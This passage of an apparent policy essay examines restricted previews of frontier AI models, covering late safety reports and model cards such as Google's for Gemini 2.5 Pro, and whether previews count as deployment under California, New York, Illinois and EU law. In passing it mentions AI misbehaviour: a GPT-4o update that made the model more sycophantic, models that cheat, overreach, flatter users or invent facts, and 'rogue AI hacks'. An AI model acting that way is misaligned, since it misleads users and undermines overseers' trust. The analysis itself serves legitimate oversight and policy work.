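Partners can gain commercially too, depending on the terms. Glasswing's partners could use Mythos Preview only for defence, so it gave them no obvious commercial advantage. The GPT-5.6 partners could use a new model for programming and other work while their competitors waited. A thirteen-day head start is a small advantage, but it would add up if the same companies got early access to every model.

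The sharpest criticism is of the government's role in choosing. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also saw an informal licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics worry that, without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies and leave others with no legal remedy.

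The government's defenders could answer that OpenAI agreed to the request, that the preview was short, and that officials had only three weeks between the order and the launch to set anything up. Those are fair excuses for June, but they get weaker each time this happens. Publishing the criteria for choosing partners would not help an attacker much, and Google, for example, has published an outline of its criteria.

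Limited previews also make independent scrutiny harder. Zorz pointed out that Google did not name the hospital software in which Argon found the flaw, or say whether anyone had repaired it. Google has good reason not to name software that is still vulnerable, but outsiders cannot check the preview's most impressive result without the name. Google's other evidence that Argon finds flaws well came from tests run by Google and Wiz. All three developers let outside experts test their models, but chose those experts themselves. The old proposal for a neutral board to pick early testers would therefore make more sense here than it did for GPT-2.

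Letting in more people would address most of these complaints but make the model less secure. Suppose each partner organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of letting an outsider use the model, through a stolen password or a careless contractor. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 2% with 20 partners and about 48% with 650, and Google has since added hundreds more. The damage need not be permanent, because the developer can cut off an account, but it has to notice the breach first. This is a reason for Fairwind's rules on tracking employees and for Anthropic's 30 days of stored data.

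## Preview labels and voluntary promises to publish safety reports

People without access to a limited preview learn about the model's safety mostly from what the developer publishes. Google and several other developers have promised governments that they will publish safety information about their most powerful models. In 2025, Google and its critics disagreed over what those promises required for a model Google called experimental.

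### What the developers promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that leading AI companies, including Google, made to the US government in July 2023. In the sixth, the companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety tests the company ran, the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and any weaknesses that make the model unsuitable for some uses. Companies could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

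"Within scope" limits the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that in 2023 meant models such as GPT-4. The promise has no exception for experimental releases and no deadline for the report. But it covers only "public" releases, and a preview open only to 20 chosen companies is hardly public, so a developer could hold one without having to publish a report.

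The second set of promises dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists 16 organisations that signed, among them Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. They promised to assess a model's risks at several stages, "including before deploying that model or system". Two later paragraphs concern openness:

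- Paragraph VII promises "public transparency" about how the company carries out its commitments. A company can hold back details that would increase risk, or that are commercially sensitive out of proportion to the public benefit.
- Paragraph VIII promises to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks.

The companies also affirmed a list of good practices, including reporting publicly on a model's capabilities and limitations. Again, the text makes no exception for experimental models and sets no deadline for a report on a particular model. But it never defines "deploy", which left room to argue about when deployment begins.

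### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Anyone could use it for free, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the AI-risk campaign group PauseAI. Google published no safety report with the model. Within days it extended access to all non-paying Gemini users, whose number TIME put at hundreds of millions. Google explained on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap".

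On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental. Doshi said Google wanted to release such models in a limited way, collect feedback and improve them. Once the model was ready for production, Google would publish a card on the tests it had already run.

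On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the model was almost certainly powerful enough to be covered by the White House commitments. They had asked Google whether the British or American government's AI safety institute had tested it, but Google did not answer.

Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, when it made a preview version available. The card was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, and it did not mention outside testers. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google called any suggestion it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said a more detailed technical report would come once the final version was fully available.

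Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He noted it lacked details such as the results of attempts to extract instructions for biological weapons. He thought Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had a new policy of holding back the results until it released the model to all its users.

On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. It mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them. The 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) shows that the March model had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google sets its alert thresholds well below what it calls critical capability levels, at which a model might pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The March model had not reached a critical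 level, but Google thought later models might "in the foreseeable future". It planned to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

A longer report appeared in late June, the same month as the stable version and about three months after the first release.

The dispute revived on 29 August, when the activist group PauseAI UK published a letter from 60 British lawmakers (63 have now signed) to the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. It demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and disclose which governments and outside groups test each model and when.

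Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its checks included tests by the UK AI Security Institute. It also named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it told TIME that it gave the UK institute the model only after the March release.

### Which side the texts support

Google said it had tested the model before release and would publish the safety reports once it had a finished product to describe. Its critics replied that the risk had already begun because anyone on the internet could use the model, which the lawmakers described as "deployed in every meaningful sense".

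The critics are right that the promises covered an experimental release. The White House commitment applies to "public releases", and this was one. The companies said they would publish reports because people should understand the limitations of the systems they "use or interact with", which applies equally to experimental models. Doshi's argument might have worked for a small trial, but not for a release to hundreds of millions of users.

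If experimental models were exempt, a developer could also avoid ever reporting on a model by never removing the label. Gemini 2.0 Pro came close to this. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's cards, the model came out "as an experimental model only", and the list has no card for it. Google later published some comparisons with Gemini 2.0 models in the card for their successor, but this was too late to help people decide whether to use the older models.

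The critics' case is weaker on timing, because neither set of promises sets a deadline that a card published after 22 days would have missed. But a promise that a company could keep at any time, even after withdrawing the model, would mean little. Since the reports are supposed to inform users, the promises are most naturally read as calling for publication at release or soon afterwards. The White House commitment also lists the results of adversarial testing, so if Bankston was right about what the first card left out, Google had still not fully kept its promise by 16 April.

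It is harder to judge whether Google had done all the relevant tests before 25 March. The Seoul commitments require a company to assess risks before deployment but not to publish the assessment by then, so the late model card doesn't prove that the tests were late. But Google's spokesperson mentioned only "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and the model card covers tests for dangerous capabilities separately. According to the card, results from Gemini 2.0 had given Google confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level, but the card doesn't give a date for the equivalent tests on Gemini 2.5 itself. Google may have finished them before the release or relied on the older model's results for a while, and outsiders had no way to check in March.

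The lawmakers relied mainly on paragraph VIII, about outside testers. Google could argue that this paragraph commits it to a general account of how outsiders take part, not a list of testers for every model. Google also did not have to give the UK institute early access, because the commitments require companies to consider outside tests only "as appropriate". Still, Google took about five months to say which outsiders had tested the model, after journalists had asked directly, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain their role. The lawmakers were also a little unfair, because they complained about the "minimal" first card without mentioning the longer documents of April and June.

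OpenAI had a better excuse when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. Both sets of promises exempt models that are behind the most advanced ones, but not models that a developer calls experimental. Critics could still ask whether GPT-4.1 was dangerous, since OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o.

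### How developers have behaved since

The table below uses the first outside access that each developer announced. Some chosen testers had the models earlier.

| Model | Label or status at first | First outside access | First public safety document | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental, open to all | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Six or eight pages, with 17 more on 28 April |
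| Gemini 3 Pro | No preview label on its card | November 2025 | November 2025, by the 18th | Eight pages, plus a longer report on severe risks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Preview, restricted | April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Full system card |
| GPT-5.6 | Preview, restricted | 26 June 2026 | 26 June 2026 | System card, updated on 9 July |
| Gemini 4 Argon | "Rolling out soon", restricted | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026, unless there was an earlier card | More than 90 pages |

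Google published safety documents much more quickly for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives November 2025 as the date of both the card and the model's release. It links to the longer *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from the same month.

That report also partly meets the lawmakers' first demand. Google says it tests for dangerous capabilities for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. This is broader than the lawmakers' definition because it includes restricted previews, which are external but not public. However, it doesn't commit Google to publishing the results at that point. The report does less to meet the third demand. It describes outside tests of whether the model could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but calls the testers "third party evaluator(s)" and does not name them.

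Anthropic and OpenAI both published system cards while access to their models was restricted, although the White House commitment did not require it. OpenAI had been slower with Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web searches. It released the tool in February 2025 and published a safety report 22 days later, according to TIME. Google took equally long with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it had labeled experimental, but Deep Research had no such label.

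It is unclear whether Google published any safety document for Argon when the first partners got access on 30 September. The earliest documents with an exact date are from 13 October, when Google opened the model more widely. They include *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post about the model's safety work. Google DeepMind's list gives the model card the same date, but it shows only the latest update, so an earlier version could have existed. The long safety report is dated only October 2026.

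If there was no earlier card, the public waited thirteen days for a document, and at first nobody could have known how long the wait would be. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google had not confirmed a general launch date. The announcement included some claims about safety testing, but a company's summary of its own tests is a poor substitute for the results.

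This would not have broken the White House promise, since Argon was not yet public. But it does expose a weakness in the promise, because when a developer restricts a model it thinks is unusually dangerous, the restriction also removes the duty to publish a report. Google may have briefed its partners privately. They were letting Argon examine their code, so they would certainly have had a use for the information in the safety report's section on cheating and overreach.

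xAI and Meta are harder to compare. The xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) dates from 19 September 2025, but xAI did not present that model as a preview there. It had released the larger Grok 4 in July without a safety report, according to TIME. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. And the experimental Llama 4 model on LMArena was different from the one that people could download, so a card for the downloadable model would not settle how the experimental one behaved.

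### Reporting early or late

A developer that publishes a report on the first day of a preview may describe a model it is about to change. If it waits for the finished version, the report will be more accurate but will come too late for everyone who used the preview.

Google's card from May 2025 makes it possible to see how much one model changed in about six weeks of previews:

| Measure | March version | May version |
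|---|---|---|
| Programming problems solved (LiveCodeBench) | 70.4% | 75.6% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| Change in text safety violations, compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro | −7.0% | −8.6% |
| The same, across several languages | −2.14% | −1.87% |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 48 | 21 | 22 |

The May version was better at programming than the March version and slightly worse at mathematics, but its safety results were much the same. A safety report on the March version would have been a reasonable guide to the May one.

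Google evidently thought many of its March results still applied to the May version. It 	repeated its child safety tests and part of its hacking tests, but relied on the March results for weapons, automated AI research and deception. It is difficult to see why results good enough to support the release of a new version were too provisional to publish.

Models don't always change this little. In April 2025, about a month after the previous version, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o far more sycophantic. Readers of a safety report on the older version would have had no warning of this. Developers therefore need to identify the version an early report covers and say when a later version behaves differently.

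Even a report published on the day of release may not describe the exact model people get. Outside testers examined an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google also ran its full set of weapons tests on an earlier version. It then ran limited extra tests on the final version and found no reason to repeat the rest. xAI tested what it called a "near-final release checkpoint" of Grok 4 Fast, meaning a copy saved shortly before development ended. Some mismatch is normal because testing takes time, and a developer that waited to test the final model in full might never publish on time.

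When a developer publishes a safety report late, people have already used the model without it, and the developer cannot undo that. If people had used Gemini 2.5 Pro equally on each of the 94 days from its release to 27 June, when Google last updated its model card, 23% of that use would have taken place before Google published any card and 36% before it published the detailed test results. The number of users probably grew over that period, which would make both shares smaller, but even a small share of hundreds of millions of users is a lot of people.

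People other than users also lose out. A bank's security team might have prepared differently if it had known in March that a free model had reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Outside researchers could also have pointed out gaps in the tests while the model was still changing. Google said it released experimental models to get feedback, and testers can give better feedback if they know what the developer has already checked.

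There are decent reasons not to require a full safety report on the first day of a preview. A report of more than 90 pages takes a long time to write, and hasty reports contain mistakes. Publishing details of weak safeguards before fixing them might help attackers. A developer that had to finish the report before any outsider could use the model might also skip the preview, and then the general public would be the first to encounter the model's faults.

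### A short card first

A developer can avoid most of this conflict by publishing a short card when the first outsiders get access and a longer report later. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-5.6, although its first document was already a full system card. Google had both kinds of document in 2025. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) distinguishes model cards, which give essential information and which Google may update, from technical reports, which resemble academic papers. It describes the Gemini 2.5 technical report as covering the generally available models. But Google published even the short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late.

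The first card could be two pages long if it gave the exact version tested, which tests were finished and which were still to come, any alert threshold the model had reached, and who outside the company had tested it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most useful fact was probably its result against the alert threshold for cyberattacks, which fits in one sentence. If Google didn't yet have that result on 25 March, a sentence saying so would also have been useful.

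The risk is that the developer never publishes more than the short card. If it promises a full report at general availability, it can delay the report for as long as the model stays in preview. Google last updated its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, and the model was still a preview in July. It would be better to promise the full report within a fixed time after outsiders first get access, such as 30 days, whatever the model's label is by then. If the developer has already replaced the model, it can report on the old version and list the differences.

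Developers should also keep the old editions of their cards. When Google updated the Gemini 2.5 Pro card in May 2025, it relabeled the model previously called "Preview" as "Experimental (03-25)" and used "Preview" for the new version. Google explained this in a footnote, but someone comparing the two editions could easily match the wrong results. A dated list of every edition would take almost no effort, and it would also show whether Argon's first partners had a card to read.

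The promises companies made in 2023 and 2024 are not binding and carry no penalties. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation. The companies that signed at the White House had said their promises would last only until binding rules on substantially the same issues came into force.

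## Preview labels and the law

Laws now cover some of what developers used to promise voluntarily. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, has been in force since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. None of these laws exempts models that developers label preview, beta or experimental. The American laws require a report when a developer "deploys" a model, and most of the EU's duties begin when a developer "places it on the market". A developer can do either long before general availability.

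### What California counts as deployment

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a *large* frontier developer and has extra duties.

*California SB 53* (2025), archived in AGORA, defines deploying as to "make a frontier model available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not require access to be public or paid. It excludes access given to a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier ...".

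The developer must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new frontier model or a heavily changed version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps it took to follow its safety framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

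If a restricted preview counts as deployment, the report is due by the day the first partner gets access. That is stricter than the 2023 White House commitment, which covered only public releases.

The report can be narrow, though. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. A developer could publish a compliant report on a preview without mentioning that the model flatters users or invents facts.

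SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but it does not list the tests the developer must run. The framework has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A company that put off this review until general availability would risk doing it too late, because its preview might already count as a deployment.

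A developer must publish a report even if parts of it would be dangerous to disclose. It may redact those parts to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

Some duties apply even if nobody outside the company has the model, so they also cover a developer whose preview falls outside the definition of deployment. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Most of what developers report stays confidential.

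Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

Another California law requires documentation about training data when a developer makes a generative AI system publicly available to Californians, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A preview for 20 chosen partners would probably not trigger that requirement, but it might still count as deployment under SB 53.

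### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when the governor signed an amendment, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines "deploy" in the same words as California's law, including the exclusion for "developing or evaluating" the model. As in California, the transparency report is due before or at deployment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical.

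New York's act differs in other ways. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of 15 days, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Before they "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York, large developers must also file a statement that identifies their owners and a contact. Because developing a model is enough to trigger this requirement, calling a release a preview cannot postpone the filing.

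Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. The act has the same basic definition of deployment, but its exclusion covers access mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. The addition of "researching" probably helps academics most. A political scientist who tests a model for bias is researching the model, but a chemist who asks it about proteins is not.

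The Illinois transparency reports probably become compulsory in 2027, though the date is slightly unclear. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and large developers must publish their safety frameworks from 2028. The act applies the 2028 date to the frameworks and to independent audits, and its paragraph on transparency reports has no date of its own. However, the summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could be read as postponing the reports to 2028 as well. If the reports are due from 2027, a large developer would have to summarise assessments that year under a framework that Illinois did not yet require, although California would already have made it write one.

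Illinois penalties also reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones under the engrossed version of the bill.

### Whose purpose counts

Most of the legal argument about a preview will be over the words "primary purpose". A developer usually releases a preview to learn about the model, while its users usually want to get something done, and none of the three state laws specifies whose purpose counts.

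If only the developer's purpose mattered, the exclusion would exempt most of what the rule would otherwise cover. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview and asked for feedback, so it could have claimed that it had not deployed ChatGPT even after a million people had signed up. Developers also keep studying conversations after general availability, so a company could say that it was still evaluating a product it had been selling for years.

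If instead only the user's purpose matters, the exclusion would cover people who come to test the model, such as hired red teams, and few others. This reading is narrow but workable. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes giving outside evaluators an early version to test, with a focus on catastrophic risk, which counts as evaluation on any reading. Early access for the US government under the June 2026 executive order probably counts too, since the agencies would want to measure the model's hacking ability.

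The required contents of the report support something close to the narrow reading. A large developer's report must summarise how far outside evaluators took part. If giving them the model counted as deploying it, the report would be due before they had started work. The exclusion solves this problem without needing to cover thousands of ordinary users. California's act also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include greater transparency.

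A developer could reply that the legislatures wrote "third party" rather than "professional evaluator", and that a volunteer who promises to report faults is evaluating the model in the normal sense of the word. It could add that courts are often reluctant to penalise a company for breaking an unclear rule. Both points are reasonable, and strongest when testers spend most of their time testing.

The contract would be useful evidence of whether access was mainly for evaluation. In April 2026, Google Cloud limited most of its generative AI previews to evaluation and testing, which supports that claim, but by July, Google's documentation for the Gemini API allowed customers to use previews in production. A customer who runs a shop's help desk on a preview is using the model, even if it is labelled a preview. Developers who relax their warnings about production use to please customers may therefore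 be giving up a legal argument.

Releasing a preview might count as deployment even if its terms ban production use. A customer who tries a model to decide whether to buy it is evaluating it, but so is anyone on a free trial of a finished product. A company that offered such trials to the whole country would presumably be deploying the product.

### Placing a model on the EU market

The EU's AI Act takes its terms from the law on physical products. "Making available on the market" means supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". "Placing on the market" means doing this for the first time. If a preview qualifies, its release places the system or model on the market, and later general availability has no special status.

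A free preview from a company that sells AI services would normally be part of its commercial activity. But a model is placed on the EU market only if it is supplied there. A developer could offer a preview to 20 American companies without placing the model on the EU market, as long as none of them used it in the EU.

Once a general-purpose model is on the market, its provider must have technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have more duties, including testing, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross that line, which can be before anyone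 outside the company has tried it.

The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market, but under the same paragraph, testing in real-world conditions "shall not be covered by that exclusion". An alpha test may therefore fall outside the exemption, because volunteers use the model on their own work and problems.

It is unclear how widely the limit applies. The act defines real-world testing for AI systems, meaning complete products, not for the models inside them. The detailed conditions, such as an approved test plan, informed consent and a normal maximum of six months, are for high-risk systems like software that screens job applicants, and they don't fit a general chatbot well. Losing the exemption would remove one defence for an alpha, but it would not by itself prove that the developer has placed the model on the market. That would still depend on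 whether the developer has supplied the model for use.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which general-purpose models the act covers and when. Their examples of placing a model on the market include offering it for the first time through an API, as a download from a public repository, or inside a chatbot or mobile app. The examples are based on how people reach the model, and there is no separate category for previews. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for other people. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the act.

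The Commission's general handbook on product law, the Blue Guide, does not count handing over pre-production units for testing as placing them on the market. A developer could compare a limited preview to a car maker lending prototypes to test drivers. The comparison works if the partners are testing the model, but less well if they have started using it to run their business.

### The Code of Practice

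The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. For a model with systemic risk, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" on the risks and safeguards by the time it places the model on the market. A signatory that acts in good faith and promptly sends an interim report can take up to 15 more business days.

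Fifteen business days is three weeks, about as long as Google took to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A thirteen-day preview like GPT-5.6's could end before the full report was due, but the state laws allow no such delay in reporting.

The European report is also mainly for the regulator. Signatories publish a summary only when one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, so European testers might never see the report. However, the AI Office would probably receive more detail than an American developer has to publish.

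The main change in 2026 was to enforcement. From 2 August, under the act's original timetable, the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, was mainly meant to delay the rules for high-risk systems, but would also have allowed more real-world testing of those systems. It left the definitions of "placing on the market" and "making available" unchanged.

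### Four invented releases

Suppose that a large developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that some people in each of the three states and in the EU will use it. The developer is considering four kinds of early release:

- **Partners:** 20 vetted companies get access under contract and can use the model in their own work.
- **Alpha:** 5,000 volunteers promise to send feedback but otherwise use the model as they like.
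- **Endpoint:** any API customer can call an experimental model free of charge, and the developer invites comments on a forum.
- **Comparison site:** the developer enters the model under a codename on a site like Arena.

A dagger (†) marks an answer that no court or regulator is publicly known to have decided.

| Release | California and New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Probably deployed† | Probably deployed† | Probably on the market† |
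| Alpha | Unclear, but more likely deployed than not† | Unclear, but more likely deployed than not† | Unclear, but more likely on the market than not† |
| Endpoint | Almost certainly deployed† | Almost certainly deployed† | On the market, going by the Commission's guidelines |
| Comparison site | Unclear† | Unclear, with a slightly better case for the exclusion† | Probably on the market† |

The small number of partners does not matter, because one third party is enough under the American laws. But if the partners' contract allowed only set test tasks and required a written assessment of each, the developer could fairly claim that access was mainly for evaluation.

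The developer could do the same with the alpha by assigning the volunteers exercises and forbidding any other use of the model. But then the volunteers would behave even less like the later audience. The closer an alpha is to ordinary use, the more useful it is for finding ordinary problems and the more it looks like deployment. A developer that wants a realistic test should probably accept this and publish the report.

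The endpoint is the easiest case to classify as deployment, because few of its users will post on the forum and the developer can know only that most of the others are using the model. If SB 53 had applied in March 2025, Google would have struggled to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which was free to everyone, was not deployed.

The comparison site is the hardest case, partly because it is unclear who the third party is. If it is the company that runs the site, the developer has supplied the model to an organisation whose business is evaluating models. The third party could also be the visitors, all of whom may vote, whether they come to judge models or to get free answers. A marketplace such as OpenRouter is more like the endpoint, because people choose an unnamed model there and often use it for real programming.

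If testing an unnamed model counts as deployment, the developer has to publish a report on its own website, which would make it easy to work out whose model it is. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer can send the risk report to the AI Office in private, but would still have to publish a summary of the training data. Developers who want to keep testing large models anonymously in all these places need the exclusion to apply, or have to rely on regulators not enforcing the rules.

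### Complaints and investigations

No public complaint or enforcement action under these laws appears to have turned on whether a preview was a deployment.

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned safeguards. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

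The attorney general has since opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The investigation concerns harm from the operation of OpenAI's models and may not rest on SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the hack.

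Several real previews could have raised the question of whether partners were using a model or evaluating it. The answer did not matter for the restricted previews of Mythos and GPT-5.6 in 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI published reports on the models, called system cards, when the previews began.

Google's position on Gemini 4 Argon is less clear, because it may not have published a safety document until thirteen days after the first Fairwind partners got access. If so, Google complied with SB 53 only if the exclusion applied. The partners were using Argon to look for flaws in software, which sounds like use, but Google was also adjusting the guardrails based on testers' feedback.

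Grok 4.20 raises a similar question about an open beta. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that xAI offered the model through its API and gives test scores for "Grok 4.20 Beta". xAI's model card is dated 7 April 2026, and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists the model as generally available there from 14 April. If the model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, customers had the beta before 7 April, and xAI had published no earlier report, the word "beta" would have been a poor defence.

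### Who could settle the question

A court could clarify what "deploy" means, but only if California's attorney general brought a case, and a company facing a penalty of at most $1 million might prefer to settle. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "deploy".

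New York may act first, since a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional publication requirements. The office could explain, for example, when a beta counts as evaluation. From 2028, Illinois will require independent auditors to check whether large developers complied with the reporting duties. An auditor who found a preview without a report would have to decide whether the omission was a deviation. The developer would have to publish the audit report, with any permitted redactions.

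*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing laws like SB 53, argues that California's early choices will shape how it manages AI risks for years. Regulators would not need a rule for every preview label. They would only need to specify whose purpose counts and presume that a release open to anyone is a deployment. This would address the objection that detailed rules on previews would soon be out of date because developers keep inventing new kinds of release. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a broader version of that objection, favouring required transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

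### Snapchat's My AI

Data protection law is better tested on a related question. Releasing a product early to a small group does not in itself delay the duty to assess its risks. Under the UK's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must assess the risks before it starts handling personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The duty depends on how the data is handled, so handling the first tester's messages can be enough to trigger it.

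On 27 February 2023 Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, launched My AI, a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. Snap described it as an experimental feature and first offered it to people who paid for Snapchat+. It opened My AI to all users on 19 April.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the regulation, issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap in October 2023. Snap had carried out a risk assessment before the launch, but the ICO provisionally found that the assessment did not adequately cover the technology's risks, particularly to children. The ICO warned that Snap might have to stop offering My AI in the UK until it had done a proper assessment.

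Snap then reviewed the risks more thoroughly and showed the ICO what it had done to reduce them. In May 2024 the ICO was satisfied with the revised assessment and closed the inquiry without a fine or a final order. It warned other companies to assess such risks before bringing products to market.

The ICO criticised the assessment that Snap made before launching My AI, and counted the February release to subscribers as the launch. Snap did not get another seven weeks to complete the assessment just because its first users were a smaller group who had paid for early features. This is fairly good evidence of how the regulator reads the law, but the finding was provisional and no court considered it.

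In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data through ChatGPT, which OpenAI was still calling a research preview. The authority's concerns included the legal basis for collecting training data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI restored the service in Italy about a month later, after making changes.

These rules do little to inform testers of the risks before they join. Snap had to assess the risks of My AI and satisfy the ICO, but data protection law did not require it to publish the assessment for the subscribers who tried the chatbot first.

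## Ending a preview

A developer can end a preview by promoting the model to general availability, replacing it with another preview, or withdrawing it without a successor. The developer can also leave the model in preview indefinitely.

### What to decide before the first tester joins

Before a preview starts, the developer should decide how long it must last, how much use it needs, which faults would block promotion and who signs off.

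Some problems, such as emotional reliance, take time to appear, so heavy use can't make up for a preview that is too short. The minimum preview period should start from the last major change to the model. Outsiders could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for 84 days before Google released the stable version, but they had the final preview version for only 12 of those days.

To set the amount of use, the developer can start from the highest rate of a fault that it would tolerate. Suppose that this is 1 in 10,000 conversations. By the rule of three, 30,000 conversations without a case would be enough for 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. If testers find a case, it takes more:

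| Cases found | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |

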